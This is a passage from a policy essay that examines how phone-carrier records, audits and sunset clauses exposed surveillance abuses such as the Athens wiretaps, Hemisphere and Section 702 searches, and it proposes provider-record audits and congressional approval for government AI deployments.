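With a court's approval, the agency could request the records of numbers in contact with a target (the first hop), and then the records of numbers in contact with those (the second hop). An error in the first hop could therefore spread to the second. If a company wrongly listed a number as having called the target, the second request could return the records of everyone that number had called, none of whom had any connection to the target.

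On 28 June 2018, the NSA (2018) announced it had begun deleting every call record it had obtained under the law since 2015. Some months earlier, its analysts had noticed technical irregularities in data from the companies. Because of these, the agency had received some records it had no right to have. It couldn't separate them from the rest, so it decided to delete everything. The agency said it had fixed the cause and checked that its intelligence reports relied only on properly obtained records.

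Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called this a "startling failure". Two members of PCLOB, the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, later wrote that in some of the incidents the government had made a proper request and the company had supplied incorrect data. They added that nobody knew how often companies did this under other laws, including the Stored Communications Act, so the problem may not be limited to intelligence work.

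The case is the clearest example of call records alone revealing a problem, because analysts discovered it by reading the data. The NSA then told the congressional oversight committees, PCLOB and the Justice Department, which informed the surveillance court. But the failure was technical, so the NSA had much less to lose by reporting it than an official who had deliberately broken the law would have.

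It also weakens the argument that a provider's records are reliable because the provider has no stake in the dispute, since a neutral company can still make mistakes. If a cloud provider attached a log entry to the wrong account, an investigator who relied only on that log could accuse an innocent customer. Hugging Face had some protection against such errors in 2026 because it could compare logs from two different systems. The NSA apparently had no second source good enough to tell the correct records from the incorrect ones.

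Deleting everything protected the people whose records the agency should not have received, but it also made it much harder for an outsider to find out later who those people were or how many there were.

### The Athens wiretaps

The most damaging loss of records happened in Greece. Shortly before the 2004 Athens Olympics, intruders began tapping about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister, several other ministers, senior military officers and peace activists. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony, technical documents and interviews.

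Vodafone's calls went through switches, large computers made by Ericsson. A switch can tap a call by copying the conversation to a second line, which the police can listen to with a court order. In a complete system, one program lists the taps that the company's staff have requested and another lists the taps that are running. A tap that appears only on the second list is probably illegal.

A software upgrade in 2003 had given Vodafone the part of the system that carries out taps, but the company had not yet bought the part that manages requests. The intruders added their own software to operate the taps directly. It stored the tapped numbers in a hidden part of the switch's memory and altered the commands that would have shown technicians what was running. It sent copies of the calls to a group of prepaid "shadow" phones, where somebody could listen to or record them.

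The taps went unnoticed for nearly six months. Then, on 24 January 2005, a switch began to produce error messages because some text messages had not been delivered. The intruders seem to have caused the fault while updating their software. Vodafone thought it was an ordinary malfunction and asked Ericsson to investigate. On 4 March, Ericsson reported that it had found unauthorised software.

System records therefore started the inquiry, but only by luck. The error messages recorded a problem with text messages, and the network had no records designed to reveal an illegal tap. If the intruders had not made a mistake, the taps might have continued for much longer.

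Vodafone then lost much of the evidence. On 8 March its Greek chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered technicians to remove the software, two days before he told the government about it. The removal probably warned the intruders, and made it harder to trace the shadow phones while they were still in use. In July, four months after learning of the taps, the company destroyed one site's visitor books under its normal retention policy. An upgrade that month erased the access logs on two servers. Those records might have shown who had entered the building or logged in to the switches.

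Koronias said that Vodafone had to react immediately, which is understandable because each day of delay would have let somebody listen to the prime minister's calls. But the company could have removed the taps and still copied the logs and kept the visitor books. A Greek privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

Other records later led investigators to a suspect. In 2011 it emerged that one person had bought three of the shadow phones and a fourth phone, which had called numbers registered to the US embassy in Athens. In 2015, a decade after the taps ended, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American they believed worked for US intelligence. The warrant is only an accusation, but it depended on ordinary sales and call records that companies keep for business reasons, which the intruders could not erase from inside Vodafone's switches.

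### AT&T and the NSA

The Greek intruders had to hide from the telephone company. In the United States, the NSA had AT&T's help.

After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept communications without warrants, under a program he had to renew about every 45 days. Scientific American's *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"*, a story by ProPublica and the New York Times, reports that AT&T began handing over emails and phone calls within days of the program's start in October 2001. It also installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its American internet hubs. In 2011 AT&T started giving the NSA 1.1 billion domestic mobile call records a day.

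AT&T must have had extensive records of this work, since its engineers had installed the equipment and the NSA had paid for it. The agency spent $188.9 million on the partnership in 2011 alone. None of those records led to a public inquiry. The people who could read them were working on the program or had a duty to keep it secret.

The New York Times revealed the NSA's warrantless surveillance program in December 2005. The next year Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, came forward with evidence for a lawsuit against the company. He said that in 2003 he had seen a secret room in an AT&T building in San Francisco where the NSA had installed equipment that gave it access to internet traffic, including traffic from other companies' customers.

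Klein was largely right, but his account was confirmed only years later, through NSA documents that Snowden leaked in 2013. The documents referred to the agency's partners only by code names, so reporters had to work out which company was which. A cable belonging to the partner called Fairview was damaged in Japan's 2011 earthquake, and its repair date matched that of a cable AT&T operated. Fairview had also carried out a court order to monitor the United Nations headquarters' internet line, which AT&T supplied. Former intelligence officials then confirmed that Fairview was AT&T.

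ProPublica's *Here's Why the Close Collaboration Between the NSA and AT&T Matters* quotes Kevin Bankston, the lawyer who first took Klein's allegations to court, as saying "We were treated as crazy for years". The leaked documents also contradicted officials who had told reporters that the domestic call records the NSA collected were mostly of landline calls.

AT&T may have been involved in the FBI affair too. The Inspector General kept the names of the three companies secret, but Scientific American cites testimony by the FBI's general counsel that AT&T gave agents illegal sneak peeks between 2003 and 2006.

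#### The immunity law of 2008

The lawsuit that relied on Klein's evidence might have forced AT&T to disclose its own records, because each side in an American lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other. But in 2008 Congress legalised parts of the warrantless program and gave the companies immunity for having helped with it. The Attorney General could end a case by certifying to the court that the company had received a written request saying that the president had authorised the surveillance and that it was lawful. The courts then dismissed the lawsuit against AT&T.

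The companies had a reasonable defence. The government had asked for help during an emergency and assured them that the program was legal. The companies also couldn't easily defend themselves in public, because the details were classified. Companies that expected to be sued for cooperating might refuse the next request, even a lawful and urgent one.

But immunity also protected the government from scrutiny. A company has little reason to check whether a written assurance is correct if the assurance is enough to protect it. Once the lawsuits ended, customers could no longer use them to obtain the companies' documents. They could still sue the government, but officials argued that naming the companies involved would endanger national security. In 2015 a federal judge dismissed key parts of one such case without deciding whether the surveillance was constitutional.

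The press and whistleblowers continued to reveal information after the immunity law passed. The law's main effect on the evidence was to make leaks more important, because it closed the legal route to the companies' files. Relying on leaks to uncover abuse is risky, because somebody must be willing to lose a career or go to prison.

### Hemisphere

AT&T also gave police access to Hemisphere, a database of call records. EFF reported that the company added four billion records to it every day and kept them many years longer than its competitors did. Police could use it to map a person's contacts, usually without a warrant. Courts, legislators and the public knew nothing about it until the New York Times exposed it in 2013.

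AT&T's contract helped keep Hemisphere hidden. Police had to agree not to use the data as evidence in court unless they had no other usable evidence, and to make every effort to keep the information "non-attributable to AT&T". A training document told them to "wall off" what they had learned from Hemisphere and get the same records again with an ordinary subpoena. Police call this parallel construction, and EFF calls it "evidence laundering".

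Suppose detectives learn from Hemisphere that a suspect often calls a certain number. They then send a subpoena to the company that serves that number, and the prosecutor presents the company's reply in court. The records are genuine, and the subpoena looks like the first step in the investigation. The defence has no reason to ask how the detectives found the number, so it can't challenge the Hemisphere search.

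If AT&T logged each search, comparing the dates in that log with those on the subpoenas would show that the search came first. This is much like comparing the FBI's exigent letters with the national security letters that followed them. But only AT&T and the police could make this comparison, and both wanted to keep Hemisphere out of court.

EFF was suing for records about Hemisphere and campaigning to end the program, so its account is not neutral, but the wording of the contract supports its main point. Hemisphere also shows that a company can hold excellent records, use them every day to help investigators, and still leave judges unable to see how an investigation began.

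### How often records started or confirmed an inquiry

| Case | Most useful records | What brought the problem out | Role of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exigent letters | The letters and the companies' lists of requests | An audit that Congress ordered | Confirmed the abuse and showed its scale |
| NSA call records | The data the companies supplied | NSA analysts noticed irregularities | Started the inquiry |
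| Athens wiretaps | Error messages, then sales and call records | A fault in delivering text messages | Started the inquiry and later pointed to a suspect |
| AT&T and the NSA | AT&T's internal files, which stayed secret | Press reports, Klein and Snowden | Leaked NSA documents supported Klein |
| Hemisphere | AT&T's contract and any logs of searches | Press reports | None in the original exposure, as far as is known |

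Records held or supplied by the companies started the inquiry in two of the five cases, and in both someone noticed a technical fault. No company's routine review of its bills or its file of government demands brought an abuse to public attention in any of the five. Company records clearly confirmed an abuse in the exigent letters case and helped identify a suspect in Greece. In the AT&T case, the best confirmation came from the government's files.

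Five well-known cases can't establish a general rate, because they leave out abuses that nobody discovered and any that a company quietly stopped after checking its records. But they are consistent with Microsoft's 2025 review, which also depended on a lead from outsiders.

### How cloud companies compare with carriers

Like carriers, cloud companies keep records partly for billing, and governments are valuable customers that often serve them with legal demands. Close working relationships can also make employees less likely to object. Carrier employees who worked at the FBI came to see themselves as part of its team, and Microsoft may have had a similar problem with some employees in Israel.

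The largest difference is that the toll records in the telephone cases described the victims, because officials or intruders misused the carrier's data or equipment. When a customer misuses AI on rented machines, the provider's usage records describe that customer's own activity, so they should be more useful for reconstructing the misuse than toll records were for reconstructing surveillance abuses.

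A cloud record can also be harder to interpret than a toll record. A toll record identifies both ends of a call, which gives an investigator somebody else to question, while a bill for 500 hours of chip time identifies only the customer. But an AI company may have stored the prompts and answers, and phone carriers don't normally record what callers say.

Telephone customers can't ask the carrier to stop recording which numbers they call, whereas cloud customers can often limit what the provider logs or stores. US carriers have also had to follow rules on keeping toll records and documenting interceptions. Those rules don't apply to companies that rent out computers.

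Cloud companies may be more willing than carriers to resist the government. Scientific American reported that after Snowden's leaks, some Silicon Valley companies criticised the NSA publicly and added encryption, while the telephone companies said much less. Verizon did challenge an order for bulk phone records in 2014, but lost. Google and Meta have objected to some demands for users' data. But resisting a demand for a customer's records is different from reporting a customer, which is what would bring government misuse of AI to light.

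US law protects providers that hand over records in response to a valid subpoena, order or warrant, but no equivalent of the 2008 law protects cloud companies that help a government misuse AI. Congress could pass one afterwards, as it did for the carriers, and a company that expected this would have less reason to question a doubtful request.

Cloud companies also lack an equivalent of the two lists Vodafone should have had, one of authorised taps and one of active taps. A provider can show that a government account is running AI workloads, but it usually has no list of what the agency's lawyers or ministers have approved. If the agency had to give an outside body a dated approval for each program, investigators could compare the approvals with the provider's bills. Computing that continued after an approval ended would be a reason to investigate, even if nobody could read the prompts.

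## Whether expiry dates and repeated approvals bring abuses to light

A power that ends on a fixed date continues only if somebody approves it again. This reauthorization could expose misuse in several ways. The person who signs takes responsibility for what the program has become since the last approval. New officials read the file for the first time and may object. The applicant may have to certify facts that somebody else can check. A company that supplies the data or the machines may refuse to continue without valid authorization.

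In the United States, officials, a court and Congress have each had the job of renewing surveillance programs. Their results were quite different.

### Renewal by officials: the 45-day program

President Bush's warrantless surveillance program came up for renewal about every 45 days from October 2001. Each time, intelligence officials wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, and the Attorney General signed the authorisation to confirm that it was lawful. By December 2005 Bush had renewed the program more than 30 times.

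The threat assessments were a poor test of the program, because terrorists obviously still threatened the United States and an assessment of that danger didn't show whether the NSA had followed its instructions. Very few people could read the file. Until 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew about the program, and he wrote the opinions that declared it legal.

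After Yoo left, two other lawyers in the office, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, read those opinions, found serious mistakes, and told their superiors that they couldn't defend part of the program. When the next renewal came up in March 2004, Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign in his place. On 10 March two White House officials went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft, and he refused too. Bush renewed the program the next day with the signature of his White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and others prepared to resign, and Bush then agreed to change the program. The NSA stopped collecting bulk data about Americans' emails for a few months, until a secret court approved the collection.

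New people had read the file, and the deadline forced them to sign or refuse. If the authorisation had been permanent, they could have kept objecting in memos that nobody had to answer.

But the objection stayed inside the government. The telephone and internet companies received only a hint of it, in the letters the government regularly sent to assure them that the program was legal. According to a 2007 Senate Intelligence Committee report, every letter said the president had authorised the activity, and all but one said the Attorney General had found it lawful. The exception, which covered less than 60 days, named the counsel to the president instead. A careful company lawyer could have noticed the change and asked why the Justice Department had not signed. No company is known to have stopped helping because of the change.

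The public learned of the program in December 2005, when the New York Times reported it with the help of current and former officials. None of the renewals had made it public. The people who renewed the program could also keep it secret, so even a successful objection changed the program without exposing it.

### Renewal by a court: the telephone alert list

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's applications in secret, began overseeing the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' call records. The court renewed its orders about every 90 days. It let analysts search the records for a number's contacts only if they had a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that the number was linked to terrorism.

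The NSA also kept an alert list of phone numbers. Every day it checked new call records against this list and flagged any matches for its analysts. The agency had told the court that the numbers on the list met the required standard, but on 15 January 2009 the Justice Department informed the court that most of them did not. According to Judge Reggie Walton's order of 2 March, the NSA had approved only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers under the standard.

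1,935 ÷ 17,835 ≈ 11%

The other 15,900 numbers, about 89% of the list, lacked the required approval. Walton concluded that the safeguards had never worked effectively.

The court had renewed the program about a dozen times over more than two and a half years, most recently in December 2008, without discovering this. It relied on the NSA's written descriptions and didn't inspect the list. The problem came out the next month, after Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA and asked follow-up questions about how the system actually worked.

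The court could at least respond once it learned of the violations. It made the NSA ask permission for each search, except in emergencies that threatened someone's life. The agency also had to review the whole system, and it found more violations. The court let the NSA approve its own searches again in September 2009.

The public found out four years later, when the government released the orders after Snowden's leaks and a lawsuit by EFF. By then Congress had renewed the underlying law, in 2010 and 2011. The telephone companies could not have exposed the violation from their own records, because they handed over everything and never saw the alert list. A cloud company whose machines run such a list would be better placed to do so, because it might have logs of the searches.

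### Renewal by Congress: Section 702

Surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act needed regular approval from both a court and Congress. Congress enacted the section in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from the privacy group anoni.net. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certified the rules they would follow, and the surveillance court reviewed them. The law was set to expire every few years unless Congress renewed it.

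The collection includes messages between foreign targets and Americans. The FBI can search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Most of the argument over renewal has been about these searches.

#### The improper searches and the 2024 renewal

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that the department's National Security Division, which regularly reviews samples of the FBI's searches, found a sharp rise in improper ones from about 2016. Many FBI employees misunderstood the rule that a search had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Some ran large batches, so one bad search term could produce many violations. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practices violated both the law and the Constitution, partly because the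 bureau kept inadequate records of its searches for Americans.

The FBI changed its systems and training, but serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes more than 20,000 searches on people affiliated with groups suspected of involvement in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The Justice Department later decided that these searches were unlikely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

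These disclosures shaped the debate before Congress renewed the law in April 2024. The renewal required FBI employees to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before each search for an American and to write down a reason for the search. It banned most searches whose only purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime. The Justice Department had to audit, within 180 days, every search that the FBI identified as concerning an American, and its inspector general had to review the results.

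The official count of such searches had already begun to fall before the new law, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026):

| 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119,383 | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |

#### The filter tool

Around August 2024, four months after the renewal, the National Security Division learned of an FBI search tool. An employee could pick a target's telephone number or email address, see a list of the people who had been in contact with it, and read the messages of anyone on the list. The division was concerned that each selection from the list was a separate search that had to follow all the rules. The FBI had not tracked these searches, so nobody knows how many there were.

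Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told CyberScoop that most of the searches would probably have followed the rules anyway, because they drew on results that already complied. He accepted that there is no data to prove this. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied that the 2024 audit still depended on the FBI to log all its searches.

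The dispute makes the government's best statistic hard to interpret. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official summary, gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for the searches that the FBI identified and the Justice Department reviewed. Reviewers would get that rate if they found 11 violations in 1,000 searches. If employees also made 500 uncounted searches and 100 of those broke the rules, the true rate would be 92.6%. The official figure would still be 98.9%, because reviewers check only the searches on the FBI's list.

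The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, says the problem has continued. It cites press reports on a secret court ruling to say that the FBI used a second, similar tool after the Justice Department shut down the first, and that the NSA and CIA have their own tools. The court issued the ruling in March 2026, when it approved the program for another year. *Senators* (2026), a VPNLab article relaying a WIRED report, says the court objected that analysts were using filters without the approvals, written reasons or records the law requires. The Trump administration planned to appeal.

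So the court did identify a problem during its yearly renewal this time. But the ruling is still secret. The government promises in its documentation to review such rulings for release within 180 days, and that period ended in September. EPIC, a privacy organisation, sued for a copy on 24 November.

#### The lapse in June 2026

The law was due to expire in April 2026, but Congress kept it in force until 12 June with short extensions. The House failed to pass another extension on 11 June (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the law expired the next day.

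Misuse of the searches was only one reason legislators resisted renewing Section 702. Democrats turned against an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Earlier in the year, one Republican had said she would support renewal only if Congress attached an unrelated elections bill. A deadline lets legislators demand concessions on whatever they care about most, which may not be misuse of the searches.

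The surveillance continued anyway because, under a transition clause, orders in force when the law expires remain valid until their own end date. The Brennan Center calculates that the court's March approval will last until 17 March 2027. After that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

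It was less clear at the time whether agencies could add new targets under the existing approval. Defense One (2026) called this a more immediate concern than the end of collection.

#### The companies' warnings

Some companies had threatened to stop complying when the law expired. In April 2024, one told the NSA that it would stop the following Monday, and another suggested that it would stop at midnight on Friday, according to the Press Herald. *US intel officials scramble to keep surveillance law running* (Grayer, Perez and Lyngaas, CNN, April 2026) reported that carriers had privately given similar warnings that year. They feared customers could sue them for handing over data under an expired law.

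A 2008 case involving Yahoo had largely settled whether companies must keep obeying surveillance orders after the law behind them expires. Yahoo had refused to comply with orders under a temporary surveillance law, which expired while the dispute was before the surveillance court. The court held that the orders remained in force and that it could still enforce them. The transition clause for Section 702 has similar wording and also keeps the companies' protection from lawsuits. According to the Brennan Center, a company that disobeys a valid order faces fines of at least $250,000 a day.

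Collection did not stop in June. The companies' warnings put pressure on Congress, but they were not evidence of abuse, and the companies did not present them that way. They wanted to know whether their orders were valid. Senator Mark Warner, a former telecoms executive, told The Record that some of them don't mind taking part "as long as they get indemnification". A carrier can notice that an order has expired, but it cannot detect improper searches because it does not see what FBI employees search for after it hands over the messages.

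Even a company that objects on principle may not inform the public. Yahoo fought the orders it received in a secret court, and the public didn't learn until 2013 that Yahoo was the company involved.

#### The position in December 2026

In November the Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters hoped to add it to the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) criticised this plan because the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program. More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan and asked for a warrant requirement. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic, as saying he had never felt so close to real reform.

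In early December Congress had still not restored the law. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports a government estimate that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. Both sides know that this makes a permanent end to the program unlikely.

### The deadline or the audit?

The best recent defence of sunset clauses is Lauenroth (2025), *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, in the Georgetown Law Journal. His main argument is that sunset clauses shift the burden of winning a vote to those who want to keep a power. The president can veto a bill that takes back a permanent power, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. When a power is due to expire, its supporters need a majority in both houses to keep it. Legislators can therefore attach conditions to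 the renewal, and a president who vetoes the conditions loses the power too.

He points out that the 2018 and 2024 renewals of Section 702, which added privacy protections, passed each house with between 61% and 66% of the vote, slightly less than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The point is good in principle but less convincing for 2024, because several of the new rules copied ones the FBI had already adopted. A president might well have signed those without a deadline.

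Lauenroth also argues that an approaching deadline makes the government explain itself. Before the 2024 renewal, it released an unprecedented number of court opinions, internal rules and assessments of the FBI's searches. He counts 27 articles on the website Lawfare with "Section 702" in the title in 2023, when the deadline was close, and five in 2018. But people were also discussing the FBI's violations in 2023, so the count can't show how much of the interest came from the deadline.

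He concedes that in the best-known American cases of this century, a leak, an internal investigation or a revelation of abuse started the public debate, and the deadline made it more serious. He thinks it is hard to say in general which comes first.

The opposite view is that renewals become routine. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012 without major changes, even though a required inspector general's review had made seven recommendations that September. US presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Britain's Parliament passed a temporary anti-terrorism law in 1974 and kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent one in 2000. People who renew the same measure for years have little reason to examine it closely, especially if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

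Both views fit the evidence if the deadline and the audit serve different purposes. People with access to the underlying records found the violations. Justice Department reviewers found the FBI's improper searches and the filter tool, and the department's lawyers found the problem with the NSA's alert list. An audit that Congress ordered when it renewed the Patriot Act revealed the FBI's exigent letters. The inspector general reached the same conclusion about Section 702 in 2025: "Oversight was the reason" past problems had come to light.

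The deadline helped get the audits ordered and made Congress act on their findings. Congress could order an audit without a sunset clause, but the agency would have less to fear from the results. The March 2004 refusal is the main case in which the need for renewal itself forced a confrontation, and even then two lawyers had already spent months examining the program.

Audits can also weaken between renewals. According to the inspector general, the FBI office that audits searches has always been short of staff. In March 2025 its employees learned that the office would lose its independent leadership and move into another division. The inspector general could examine only one year of searches under the new rules and declined to conclude that the problems were over.

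### Congressional approval for major uses of AI

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a similar control for government AI. O'Keefe, who works at the law and AI think tank LawAI, shares Forethought's worry that AI systems would obey orders that soldiers and civil servants might refuse. He adds that a single system could eventually do the work of a whole department. The Senate already has to approve the people who run departments, so he thinks Congress should also approve the systems that could replace much of their staff.

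Congress would first list the government activities most open to abuse, which he calls Protected Use Cases. His suggestions include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments within the United States. The law would then ban AI from these activities unless Congress had approved the particular system. It would exempt testing, and would probably also exempt narrow AI tools that are unlikely to displace many civil servants.

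To get approval, the president would send Congress the test results and a description of the system, its safeguards, its permitted and forbidden uses, who could operate it, and what changes the government could make later. Congress would then negotiate and pass an ordinary law. For risky systems, the law could include an expiry date, strict reporting requirements, and a rule that any breach of the conditions would cancel the approval. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and companies that deliberately helped them, could face civil and criminal penalties.

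The penalties for companies are a strong part of O'Keefe's proposal because they would give an AI company good reason to check that Congress had approved a system before supplying it. After 2008, by contrast, an American carrier could rely on a written assurance that surveillance was legal.

Critics object that Congress is badly divided and knows little about AI. O'Keefe accepts this and suggests a new congressional office with technical experts, some working for each party and some for both. The lapse of Section 702 supports the objection, since a dispute over one appointment helped end a program that leaders of both parties wanted to keep. If an AI system for detecting benefit fraud or cyberattacks needed renewal in the same month, it could also lapse for reasons unrelated to how it worked.

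His examples are also mostly domestic. Congress would have to extend the list for the approval rule to cover a military that used AI to sort intercepted calls of people abroad, like those Unit 8200 allegedly stored on Azure.

### What a renewal would have to certify

A provider's records would be most useful when an agency seeks to renew an approval, because reviewers can then compare the plan that was first approved with what happened. The agency would sign a set of specific statements, and the cloud or AI company would separately send an auditor the records needed to check them.

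| What the agency would certify | Provider records to check | What a mismatch might mean |
|---|---|---|
| The program used only the approved accounts | Customer files and bills for every account the agency pays for | Somebody moved work to an account outside the approval |
| It ran only the approved models | Model names and versions in the audit log | The agency switched to a model with different abilities or fewer safeguards |
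| It stayed within the approved amount of computing | Chip-hours or tokens on the bill | The program grew, or staff used it for something else |
| Only authorised people used it | Lists of users and sign-in records | Outsiders or unapproved officials had access |
| Logging stayed on | Records of changes to the log settings | Somebody turned the logs off for a time |
| Its purpose did not change | Contracts, support tickets and emails | The agency asked for help with a task it had not declared |

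Suppose Congress approves 20,000 chip-hours per quarter and the agency certifies that it used 18,500, but the company billed it for 31,000. The auditor would ask about the unreported 12,500 hours. The explanation might be innocent, such as a failed test or machines that somebody forgot to switch off. But the agency would have to give one, and a false explanation could expose the official who signed it.

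The filter tool shows why the records should go straight from the provider to the auditor. If the agency decides what counts as a use of the system, it can leave out the uses that matter most and still report excellent compliance. The provider's bill covers all the computing on an account, whatever the agency calls it. The auditor would also need a list of all the agency's accounts, since each bill covers only one account.

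AWS keeps a 90-day history of administrative events by default, so an auditor who came once a year would find about nine months of them gone. Congress could require quarterly checks, or make the provider keep the logs until the auditor has finished. Keeping the logs longer would cost little for a single government program, and the provider wouldn't have to keep anything extra about its other customers. A classified program would need an auditor with security clearance, such as someone from an inspector general's staff or O'Keefe's proposed office.

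The law would also have to specify what happens on the expiry date. Section 702's transition clause let collection continue for up to nine months after the law ended, and rented machines will keep running until somebody turns them off. A short wind-down period would protect essential services without leaving an unapproved program in place for most of a year. The provider should know whose signature it needs, so that the president's counsel could not sign in place of the official Congress named. It should have legal protection only while it holds a valid approval.

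Providers could use a simpler version for large private contracts. When a company renews, it would confirm who owns it and what it uses the computing for, and the provider would compare the answers with the company's bills and correspondence. This might catch a business whose work had gradually changed. It would do little about a fraudster who rents machines for a week and never renews.

The last row of the table would remain the hardest to check. An agency could compile lists of peaceful protesters using an approved model on approved accounts, within its budget and with every log switched on. Its bills and sign-in records would match the certificate. An auditor would have to read some of the prompts to discover the misuse, or someone who had seen them would have to report it.
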